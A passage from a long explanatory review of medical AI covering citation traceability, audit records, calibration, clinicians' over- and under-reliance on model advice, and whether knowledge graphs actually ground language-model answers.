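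That lead is less impressive than it looks, because the physicians in the main analysis saw only the text of the answers, without the citations. The results were similar for a smaller group who saw them. The physicians also rated which answer was easier to verify, but when two of them judged the same pair, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the participants, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it.

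The results of each study favoured the kind of product whose users had supplied the questions. Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence, and they say the real questions in the *Nature Medicine* study came from an organisation's own version of ChatGPT. Neither study can show whether traceability reduces accuracy, because the products also differ in their underlying models, searches and writing style.

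Comparing one model with and without retrieval is more informative. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, GPT-4o answered 130 neurology questions four times each. With documents to consult, its share of correct answers rose from 60% to 87%, and its share of wrong ones fell from 12% to 4%. The researchers judged the answers against US neurology guidelines, and retrieval suits questions of that kind. On MedQA, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found that retrieved facts changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points in either direction, a difference that could be due to chance.

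Retrieval therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate, and it can help a great deal when the documents contain something the model doesn't know. Requiring a source for every sentence is more likely to do harm. Wu and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect support score by quoting its sources word for word. Such a system could repeat the apixaban rule but not apply it to the 82-year-old woman.

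### Real sources that mislead

A source list can make an answer look traceable when it isn't. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. SourceCheckup checks the first two. The third requires medical judgement, and an answer can fail on it even if its recall and precision are both 100%.

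For example, the label's two-of-three rule is for patients with atrial fibrillation. If a model quoted it accurately for a patient taking apixaban to treat a clot in the leg, the citation would be real and would support the statement, but the rule would not apply to that patient. An old version of a guideline or a study that left out patients like the one being treated can mislead in the same way.

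Models also exaggerate weak evidence. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested GPT and Gemini models on drafting updates to a guideline on a rare lymphoma. Both models tended to describe modest benefits as "practice-changing", and Gemini often presented early trial results as standard care. GPT also took the wrong data from studies 15 times and invented 12 studies. Checking only that each reference existed would have caught the invented studies but not the exaggeration.

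The choice of sources matters too. AI Overviews cited fewer than half of the top five ordinary search results for the same question, and used more commercial health sites and fewer academic and government ones. The cited pages scored slightly lower on four of six credibility criteria. Hospitals can partly avoid this by limiting a system to approved documents. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose facts are linked to passages in Chinese diabetes guidelines, and reports almost no invalid citations.

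These methods don't work for claims that a model recalls from its weights. Thousands of documents may state the same fact, and each one adjusts the parameters slightly during training, but no record is kept of which document caused which adjustment. Where developers publish their training text, anyone can search it for a matching sentence, but a match doesn't show that the model learned the claim there. Testing this directly would mean removing the document and training the model again, which would be extremely expensive and would usually show nothing, because the model would still learn the fact from the other documents.

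### What an audit record should contain

Investigators can't rely on asking the model again, because it may give a different answer to the same prompt. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study in neurocritical care, lists this among the reasons why nobody could exactly reproduce the references it collected. The researchers used commercial web interfaces, where they could not control the randomness or the hidden instructions that vendors add to a prompt.

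Vendors also change their models, as may have happened when GPT-5.2's MedQA score fell within four months. For OpenEvidence, Feng and colleagues could give only the date on which they used it, because no version number was available. A hospital that wants to reconstruct an answer therefore has to save the evidence when the system produces it. A usable record would contain:

- the date and time, the user and the patient
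- the exact model version, the company that ran it, and its settings, such as how much randomness it allowed
- the whole input, including hidden instructions, with the origin and date of every piece of patient data
- the search terms and the full text of each retrieved passage, with the version of the document it came from
- the whole output, with any reasoning trace, and a note of which citations the software added afterwards
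- any refusal, error or switch to another model
- every later edit, who made it, and what the clinician finally ordered

The text of the passages matters because a web page may have changed by the time anyone investigates. In the case of the man who had a stroke, investigators would find the misfiled letter by checking where the patient data came from. EU law will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but hospitals should not assume that a vendor's log includes all of this. They need to ask for it in the contract and protect the records as carefully as the patient data they contain. If a doctor uses a public chatbot in a web browser, the hospital will probably have no record at all.

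With a full record, investigators could correct the weight to 80 kg, rerun the input several times to allow for chance, and see whether the dose rises to 5 mg. They need the same model version to do this. If the vendor has withdrawn it, they can no longer test why the system gave its answer, although the record still shows what it did. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep a copy of every version it has used.

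## Whether people believe the right answers

A complete record shows investigators what a doctor read on the screen, but not whether the doctor should have believed it. Experiments have found both over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means ignoring or rejecting right advice. In some experiments, written explanations made people follow the model more without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

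### What would make an answer credible

Four things would give a doctor good grounds for believing a model's answer:

- a record of accuracy on the same task with similar patients
- calibration, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- stability, so that rewording a question without changing its medical content doesn't change the answer
- known conditions under which the model fails, such as a patient who meets only the creatinine criterion for a lower dose of apixaban

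A model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(answer is right | stated confidence is c) = c

If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. To test this, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives 400 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points. A chatbot that writes "I'm 80% sure" needs the same test, because it generates that number the same way it generates any other text.

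Calibration alone isn't enough. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. A model can also be calibrated on average but badly overconfident about some patients. Suppose four in five patients have a common form of a disease and the rest have a rare form. If the answers given with 80% confidence are right for 90% of patients with the common form and 40% of those with the rare form, 80% of them are still right overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4).

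### Why exam scores are weak evidence

An exam question supplies the relevant facts, but a patient has to decide what to mention and then what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this matters. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, name the conditions that might be relevant, and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

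When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group did better than these users at naming conditions and about as well at choosing what to do.

Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, depending on the model, but in almost half of those conversations or more, the person didn't include it in the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39% were correct, so people were not much better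 than chance at picking the right suggestions.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. Two people gave a model very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that slightly different wording would have produced the opposite advice.

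MedQA scores didn't predict any of this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Using a language model to play the patient didn't work well either. The simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of conversations, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

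The three models date from 2024, and current ones would do better on their own. They may also be better at asking for missing details, but the study gives no reason to infer this from their exam scores. Users with some medical training may get more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

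Trials in ordinary care give better evidence than exams or scenarios because they include what can go wrong between the model and the patient. In the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 groups of visits, one for each clinician, to care with or without a language model's support, and analysed 9,347 visits.

### What explanations did to people judging moles

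People in Bean and colleagues' study often failed to use right answers. A large experiment on skin images shows how easily people also accept wrong ones. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, after a 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues titled *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In the first part, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every image both with and without help from an image-recognition model. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two.

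All four groups saw the model's answer and its confidence, and the first group saw nothing else. The second also saw a heat map of the areas that had contributed to the answer, and the third saw similar images with the same diagnosis. The fourth read an explanation by GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images. GPT-4V was justifying a diagnosis that another model had made.

Help from the AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in each group compared with deciding alone, in percentage points.

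| What people saw with the answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The arithmetic shows that these figures are percentage points, although press reports, including DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), give them as percentages, which could mean a relative change. With ten right answers and two wrong ones, the average change for written explanations is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, or 7.65, which matches the reported 7.7.

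With explanations, the gain from right answers and the loss from wrong ones were both about one and a half times as large as with the bare answer. People followed the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. If the explanations had helped them recognise mistakes, the gain would have grown and the loss would have shrunk. The extra harm from wrong answers was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035), while the four groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

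The quality of the writing made surprisingly little difference. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the AI was right, people gained about 12 points more from poorly rated written explanations than from poorly rated heat maps. (The poor explanations were GPT-4V's weaker output, though DHInsights describes them as intentional.) GPT-4V rarely described a sign that wasn't in the image, and more often gave too much weight to an ambiguous one. In one case the image model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that the mole's two halves didn't match, but a dermatologist would know that this can also be true of harmless moles.

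### How accurate the AI has to be

If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the average effect of explained advice on these users is

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

This is zero when p = 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or about 0.61, so explained advice helps on average only if the AI is right more than 61% of the time. For the bare answer, the threshold is 63%. Adding an explanation to the bare answer raises accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 when the AI is wrong, so it improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

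The calculation assumes that people would rely just as much on a worse model, which may not be true if they noticed its mistakes. It also applies only to this task and these users. But it shows why the same study can be encouraging about a model that is right 83% of the time and still give reason for caution about explanations in general.

An average can also hide harm to the patients who most need a right answer. Suppose 100,000 people use an AI tool and 1,000 of them have melanoma. The tool judges 95% of the harmless moles correctly but only half of the melanomas, so its overall accuracy is almost 95%, far above the break-even point. If the effects in the table applied equally to both groups, the overall score would improve greatly because about 11,600 more people would judge a harmless mole correctly, but about 40 more would miss a melanoma.

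These numbers are invented, but the experiment's gains were similarly uneven. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points. Half of the images showed melanoma and the overall gain was 6.1 points, so accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about 1 point. A vendor should therefore report its tool's effect on users separately for serious and harmless conditions.

### Whether doctors resisted the AI's mistakes

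The second part of the study gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task. They saw photographs of many different skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Without help, they put the right condition first in 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the AI's answer alone and 17.7 with a written explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the doctors did best without an explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

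When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed. But they were right about only one case in nine to begin with, so even copying every one of the AI's mistakes would probably have lowered their accuracy only slightly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* is therefore generous in describing their expertise as a firewall.

Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more often than the doctors did. This is better evidence that experience helps, but their measure of deference has a similar weakness. They counted people as deferential if they got none of the images right when the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each image right would miss both of two such images 78% of the time (0.885²) and so count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that the most deferential people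 did worst at the task without help, since people who are bad at the task are more likely to miss those images anyway.

Written explanations helped the doctors in one way. Their confidence tracked their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 when they had no AI. Confidence can track accuracy and still be poorly calibrated. For example, doctors would be far too confident if they were 90% confident when they were right half the time and 60% confident when they were right a tenth of the time. Still, a doctor who is less sure of a wrong answer is more likely to ask a colleague or order a test. For people without medical training, explanations of wrong answers weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

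### Other experiments with clinicians

An earlier experiment had already shown that a biased model can mislead clinicians. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to judge cases of sudden breathing failure with the help of a model. Clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased model were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than when they worked alone. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to prevent this.

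Training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Bihorac also describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, where 44 doctors took a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI's answers. Doctors with accurate advice available scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. In one case, the patient's drooping eyelids and antibodies pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS and cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the case. All the doctors took the course, so they might have done even worse without it.

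Doctors may keep trusting a model even after its results show that it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran two online experiments with 223 doctors, which Khusainov (2026) describes for the Russian news site Medical Insider. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI system labelled each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond, and the doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the labels even though the recoveries showed that the labels were wrong. In one of the experiments the drug didn't work at all, and the doctors didn't notice.

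Explanations helped clinicians in some other studies. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice. Those who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers think the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. Each group had only 23 to 30 people, and the 7.2-point difference was barely significant (p = 0.040), so a larger study might find a much smaller effect.

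Explanations that use pictures and highlighted features bring smaller gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached 79.9% accuracy with an AI's answers and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

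Most of these results are single accuracy figures, which can't show whether an explanation helps people reject wrong advice. Accuracy may rise only because people accept more of the right advice. Studies need to report how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice separately, as Xu and colleagues did.

### When the label changes belief

People also judge advice by who seems to have given it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, found that people considered advice more credible and more worth following when the researchers attributed it to a human nurse rather than an AI nurse. Participants also found intuitive advice more credible than counterintuitive advice, especially when the stakes were high. Patients may therefore be least willing to believe a correct but counterintuitive answer in serious cases. People who were more sceptical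 of medicine rated the AI nurse's competence higher and the human nurse's lower.

Doctors may care less about whether advice is labelled as AI or human. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at almost the same rate whichever source they thought the advice came from. Trusting both equally is sensible if they are equally reliable, but doctors usually know something about a specialist's training and past work, and often have no comparable knowledge of a model's record.

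An AI's opinion can also change how patients see their doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment with 135 US adults. They discussed everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, and could then ask an AI assistant for a second opinion. People found the recommendation more credible when the assistant agreed with it. Disagreement made them see more medical uncertainty and think the doctor was lazier. The effect on uncertainty was strongest among people who believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

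Dr. Alex was a chatbot, and the effects appeared only among participants who found it human-like, so the results may not apply to a doctor the patient has known for years. The researchers built the assistant's disagreement into the experiment, so it was not evidence that the doctor was wrong. A real patient who sees a model disagree with a doctor usually can't tell which is right either. One of the researchers suggests that doctors explain why the AI might disagree, for example because its data came mostly from people unlike the patient.

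### What helps people reject wrong advice

Researchers often recommend showing a model's uncertainty. The Danish psychologists whom Kelly and colleagues interviewed welcomed this, but that doesn't show it would help them catch more mistakes. In the mole experiment, people lost 14.6 points from wrong answers even when they saw only the answer and the model's confidence. No group saw the answer without the confidence figure, so the experiment can't show whether the figure reduced the loss. A confidence figure would be most useful if the model were calibrated. Software could then withhold advice whenever confidence fell below a threshold, instead of leaving each patient to decide what 55% means.

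Another proposal is for clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested the order, but their results support having the human go first less clearly than they claim. When doctors saw the AI's answer and a written explanation first, the share who counted as deferential rose by 19 percentage points. Among people without medical training, it rose by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Final accuracy was about the same in either order for both groups. The large losses in the mole experiment also seem to come from people who had already given their own answer, so committing first did not protect them.

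What happens after the clinician commits to an assessment may matter. Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a system in which the clinician and the AI assess the case independently, and the AI then writes a synthesis of the two assessments. They tested it with 70 clinicians. In principle, the synthesis draws attention to disagreements, and senior clinicians in the Australian intensive care study said that disagreement is when they would look at a model's reasons.

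The mole experiment gives some support for showing people evidence instead of an argument. Wrong answers lowered people's scores by 17.0 points when shown with similar images and by 21.1 when shown with a written explanation. But wrong answers shown alone lowered scores less than either, and people without training may not know which similarities matter. Evidence is more useful when the reader can check it against something definite. The doctors in Lahore could have looked for the muscle test in the patient's file and found that it wasn't there. Showing the patient's details beside the apixaban label's criteria would allow the same kind of check.

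A hospital could test such a display by giving clinicians cases in which the model's dose is sometimes deliberately wrong, and recording how often they accept right and wrong doses. In an invented example, the model is right in 970 of 1,000 cases. The display cuts acceptance of wrong doses from 40% to 10%, but also cuts acceptance of right doses from 95% to 90%. Clinicians then accept 3 wrong doses instead of 12, but question about 49 more correct ones. For apixaban, this is worthwhile because resolving each needless doubt takes only a minute with the label. If the model were diagnosing cancer, those extra doubts could lead to 49 unnecessary biopsies.

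## Giving a model a knowledge graph to read

A screen that shows a patient's details beside a drug's dosing criteria needs a searchable store of those criteria, such as a knowledge graph. Developers often place facts from a graph in a language model's input before it answers. Because the facts are short and separate, a doctor can read exactly what the model received, which is impossible with knowledge stored in its weights. Showing that those facts explain the answer is harder. In some experiments models clearly depended on the graph, but in others they did just as well without it.

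### What a medical knowledge graph holds

The entities in a medical graph are mostly drugs, diseases, symptoms, genes and proteins. PrimeKG, a public graph from 2023, combines 20 sources and covers 17,080 diseases with just over four million relationships, according to *KGARevion* (2024), which describes a question-answering system that uses it. *Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning in Augmented Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025) counts more than 100,000 entities and 29 types of relation in it. PrimeKG can link a drug to a disease as an indication, a contraindication or an off-label use. Most other graphs lack these links, as the software paper *PyTDC* (2025) points out.

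The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, mainly matches vocabularies. It gives each medical concept one identifier, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" lead to the same entry, and it also records relations between concepts. In *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) convert a patient's notes, scans and test results into UMLS concepts and then link those concepts to PrimeKG.

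Some graphs take their facts from other databases. PrimeKG, for example, takes its links between drugs and diseases from DrugCentral. Language models fill many newer graphs by reading documents and writing out triples. Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs*, built three graphs this way from research abstracts on type 2 diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, with triples such as (insulin-like growth factor, influences, cognitive functions).

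Hu and colleagues used three language models to extract triples from Chinese diabetes guidelines. The models produced 95,538 triples, but only 15,636 remained after experts reviewed them and software merged different wordings of the same fact. The three models had only 937 of these in common, so a graph that relied on any one model would have missed many of them.

### The apixaban rule in triples

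The fact that apixaban treats atrial fibrillation fits easily into one triple: (apixaban, treats, atrial fibrillation). The dose rule is more difficult. The label halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria, and a simple attempt to store this would give:

- (apixaban, reduce dose for, age 80 or more)
- (apixaban, reduce dose for, weight 60 kg or less)
- (apixaban, reduce dose for, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more)

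Nothing here shows how many criteria a patient has to meet. If the model treats any one criterion as enough, it will recommend half the dose that the 70-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL needs. If it requires all three, it will recommend twice the correct dose for the 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg.

Designers can store the rule correctly by making the rule itself an entity:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
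|---|---|---|
| Dose rule A | applies to | apixaban for atrial fibrillation |
| Dose rule A | has criterion | age 80 or more |
| Dose rule A | has criterion | weight 60 kg or less |
| Dose rule A | has criterion | creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more |
| Dose rule A | criteria needed | 2 |
| Dose rule A | gives dose | 2.5 mg twice a day |

Expressing this rule takes six triples, and the model must receive all of them. If the search misses the triple containing the number 2, the model again has three criteria and no way to combine them. PrimeKG's three kinds of link between drugs and diseases cannot express such a rule, although the graph also includes text about drugs and diseases that might mention it.

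Language models lose conditions in much the same way when they extract triples. Experts checked 1,888 triples that Hu and colleagues' models had extracted from a 2024 guideline and found 859 of them wrong. In 57 of these errors (6.6%), the models had turned advice that applied only to certain patients or stages of disease into a general fact. Hu and colleagues warn that such errors, though uncommon, may be particularly risky, because a doctor would take the triple to apply to everyone.

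### Wrong, missing and skewed entries

Of the 859 wrong triples, 500 contradicted the guideline or had no support in it. Most of the others involved the wrong entity or relation, and 28 had the subject and object reversed. The sample was not random, so these figures don't give the error rate for the whole set. But Hu and colleagues estimated that even among the triples that best fitted the graph's rules on entities and relations, only 47.6% were correct. Software can easily check that a triple is well formed, but a well-formed triple, such as (apixaban, treats, asthma), can still be false.

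Human-curated databases also contain errors. Du and colleagues found that PrimeKG lists the anti-clotting drug fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to heparin, another anti-clotting drug. But doctors use fondaparinux to treat patients with this reaction.

Missing entries are harder to notice. If a graph has no contraindication between a drug and a disease, a model reading it cannot determine whether the drug is safe for those patients or nobody entered the risk.

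A graph built from published research also reflects what researchers chose to study and what its builders chose to keep. Anuyah and colleagues ranked abstracts partly by how much they discussed causes and biomarkers, used the top 1,000, and kept only triples about causes, so their graphs probably contain little about doses or side effects. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) guarded against a similar imbalance by retrieving 20 abstracts on a drug's uses and 20 on its harms and contraindications, so that papers about treatment would not dominate its literature search.

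A bare triple also leaves out how strong the evidence is. A triple stating that a drug treats a disease looks the same whether it comes from several large trials or one expert's opinion. Hu and colleagues partly address this by giving each triple a quality score:

Q = 0.3 × S + 0.7 × E

S measures how well the triple fits the graph's structure. E combines human review, agreement among the three models, and the number of guideline passages that support the triple. Triples that score at least 0.85 form a "core" tier, which the answering model is told to prefer. Experts who checked a sample of 300 triples from the original guidelines found about 94% of the core ones correct. But Q measures whether the fact is in the guideline, so a recommendation based on expert opinion can score as high as one based on trials.

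### From the question to the answer

A system that gives a language model a graph to read usually works in four steps:

1. Software finds the entities in the question, such as apixaban and atrial fibrillation, and matches them to entries in the graph.
2. It follows relations outward from those entries and selects a small part of the graph, called a subgraph.
3. It passes the subgraph to the model as text, or as vectors, which are lists of numbers that a second network computes from the graph.
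4. The model generates an answer from the question and the subgraph together.

Even matching a model's names to those in the graph can fail. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru first had a language model write searches of PrimeKG, the model invented entity names, and none of its searches returned results. After they added a tool that finds similar names and gave the model some examples, 82% of its searches returned results.

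Numbers need separate treatment, because software can't match "82-year-old" to "age 80 or more" by comparing names. Du and colleagues wrote rules that turn measurements into findings. In 29.9% of the 28,582 intensive care stays they examined, laboratory results showed an organ problem that was missing from the coded diagnoses, while the patient was receiving a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for that problem. Some of those contraindications may be wrong, but a system that looked up only the diagnosis codes would have missed all of them.

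The software then has to choose among the facts it reaches, since a common disease may have thousands of links. Hu and colleagues' system follows up to two relations from each entity and keeps 15 triples, ranked by

0.4 × Q + 0.6 × relevance to the question

It also retrieves five passages from the guidelines, which can supply conditions missing from the triples. For a question about drugs and high uric acid, the graph supplied the advice to use diuretics with caution, and a retrieved passage added that people who already have gout should not take them.

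With this system, the model left out the required knowledge in 16 of 301 answers, compared with about 49 when it had nothing to read. In 15 of the 16, the triple it needed was missing from the list. The researchers wrote these questions from facts already in the graph, so the system would probably fail more often on real questions.

The choice between text and vectors affects what people can inspect. Text can be as simple as one triple per line. To make vectors, a graph neural network calculates numbers for each entity from its description and neighbours, and another small network converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens. People can't read the resulting numbers as facts.

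### What a visible path can show

Developers often present the graph as a way to see how a model reached its answer. Anuyah and colleagues, for instance, write that triples make it "easier to verify how an answer was constructed". Suppose a model recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban, and the screen shows a path from the drug to the dose rule and from there to the woman's age and weight. Before treating this path as an explanation, a doctor would need to know three things:

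- which facts the software gave the model
- whether those facts are true
- whether the model used them

A saved copy of the input shows which facts the model received, but checking whether they are true requires comparing them with a source. Hu and colleagues make this fairly quick by linking every triple to the guideline passage it came from.

Neither check shows whether the model used the facts. It may have relied on a rule learned in training, or chosen the dose for some other reason, while the search software supplied the path on the screen. The path would then be accurate and traceable but not a faithful explanation. To find out, researchers have to change the graph and see whether the answers change.

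### Scrambled graphs

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, did this with models much smaller than today's. Each model combined a network that read the question with one that read ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. The models also weighted each path through the graph, and developers used the path with the highest weight as an explanation.

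The researchers altered the graph in four simple ways. They swapped relations between facts, replaced relations with implausible ones, connected facts to the wrong entities, or deleted all but ten facts. They also trained a program to distort the graph's meaning by replacing relations while keeping the model's accuracy high. The table gives one model's accuracy on two sets of questions.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
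|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Simple alterations | 51.0% to 53.4% | 67.0% to 67.6% |
| Trained alterations | 55.5% | 67.7% |

On OpenBookQA, the graph seemed to add 6 points, but almost none of the researchers' alterations to it affected accuracy. Accuracy was still 66.4% when they replaced the graph network's output with zeros, so most of the gain cannot have come from the facts in the graph. On CommonsenseQA, the simple alterations removed the whole gain, so the model did depend on the graph there. The trained alterations preserved about half of the gain.

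Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the top paths for questions the model had answered correctly. One question was about James, who decided not to print some cards because he wanted to be more personal. The original graph gave a sensible path, in which "handwritten" was an antonym of "print". In the altered graph, the relation between the two words was "not desires", which doesn't explain the answer. Even the paths from the original graph scored only about 0.1 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1, although the raters agreed with one another only slightly.

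### Known facts and invented ones

Current language models have learned far more from training than those small networks had, so a medical graph often repeats facts they have already learned. This would explain why facts retrieved from PrimeKG changed MedQA accuracy by at most 3.4 points in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's tests. Neither of the two search methods clearly helped any of the four models. A pilot with eight questions had suggested effects of up to 25 points, but these disappeared in the full test.

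The researchers then built a graph of invented drugs and diseases, so that no model could have learned the facts in training. Without the graph, the models got 21% to 23% of the questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With it, they got 99% to 100% right, so they must have used the graph.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when the model did not learn the deciding fact in training and can't work it out. This is convincing for the strongest model, which scored 92.7% on MedQA without help, but less so for the weakest, which got 29% of the questions wrong and still gained almost nothing. PrimeKG may not contain what those questions required, such as the best next step for a particular patient, or the search may have returned the wrong part of the graph. Neither problem could arise with the invented facts, because the researchers wrote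 those questions from the graph. Both researchers work for Samyama, whose graph software they were testing, although the lack of any gain on MedQA would not help sell it.

A graph can also make answers worse. Anuyah and colleagues wrote 100 questions from their combined graph of diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, and gave seven models facts from that graph. Four models scored significantly lower with the facts than without them, and none scored significantly higher. The score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.83 to 0.66. Mixtral was an exception with a different graph, on Alzheimer's alone, which raised its score from 0.80 to 0.89. The questions were easy for stronger models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99 of them correctly without a graph.

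These falls in score are disappointing, but they show that the graph influenced the models' answers. Some of the effect may have come from adding text of any kind, though, rather than from the graph's particular facts.

### Right, unrelated and missing subgraphs

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Canedo, 2026) compared giving models the right subgraph for a question with giving them one from a completely different question. Six models answered 125 general-knowledge questions. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one. One prompt let the models combine the graph with their own knowledge, and a stricter one told them to use only the facts provided.

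| Subgraph in the prompt | Own knowledge allowed | Only the supplied facts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Right one | 0.627 | 0.579 |
| Unrelated one | 0.231 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.299 (differently worded prompt) | 0.035 |

The right subgraph raised scores substantially under both prompts. When the models had an unrelated subgraph but could use their own knowledge, they scored 0.231 overall, with 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. Nearly all of the overall score therefore came from what they remembered.

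In the first column, the models scored lower with an unrelated subgraph than with none, but differences in prompt wording could account for some or all of the gap. The score of 0.299 with no subgraph comes from a third prompt, which told the models to answer to the best of their knowledge. The effect also varied by model, as GPT-5 did slightly better with an unrelated subgraph than with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost all of its score.

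Canedo had already retracted one finding because the models were compared using different prompts. Models with a graph were told to use only the supplied facts, while models without one could answer freely. The graph appeared to harm answers to questions that required three or four steps, but the apparent harm disappeared when both groups had the strict prompt. A hospital that tests a product with and without its graph should therefore use the same instructions in both tests.

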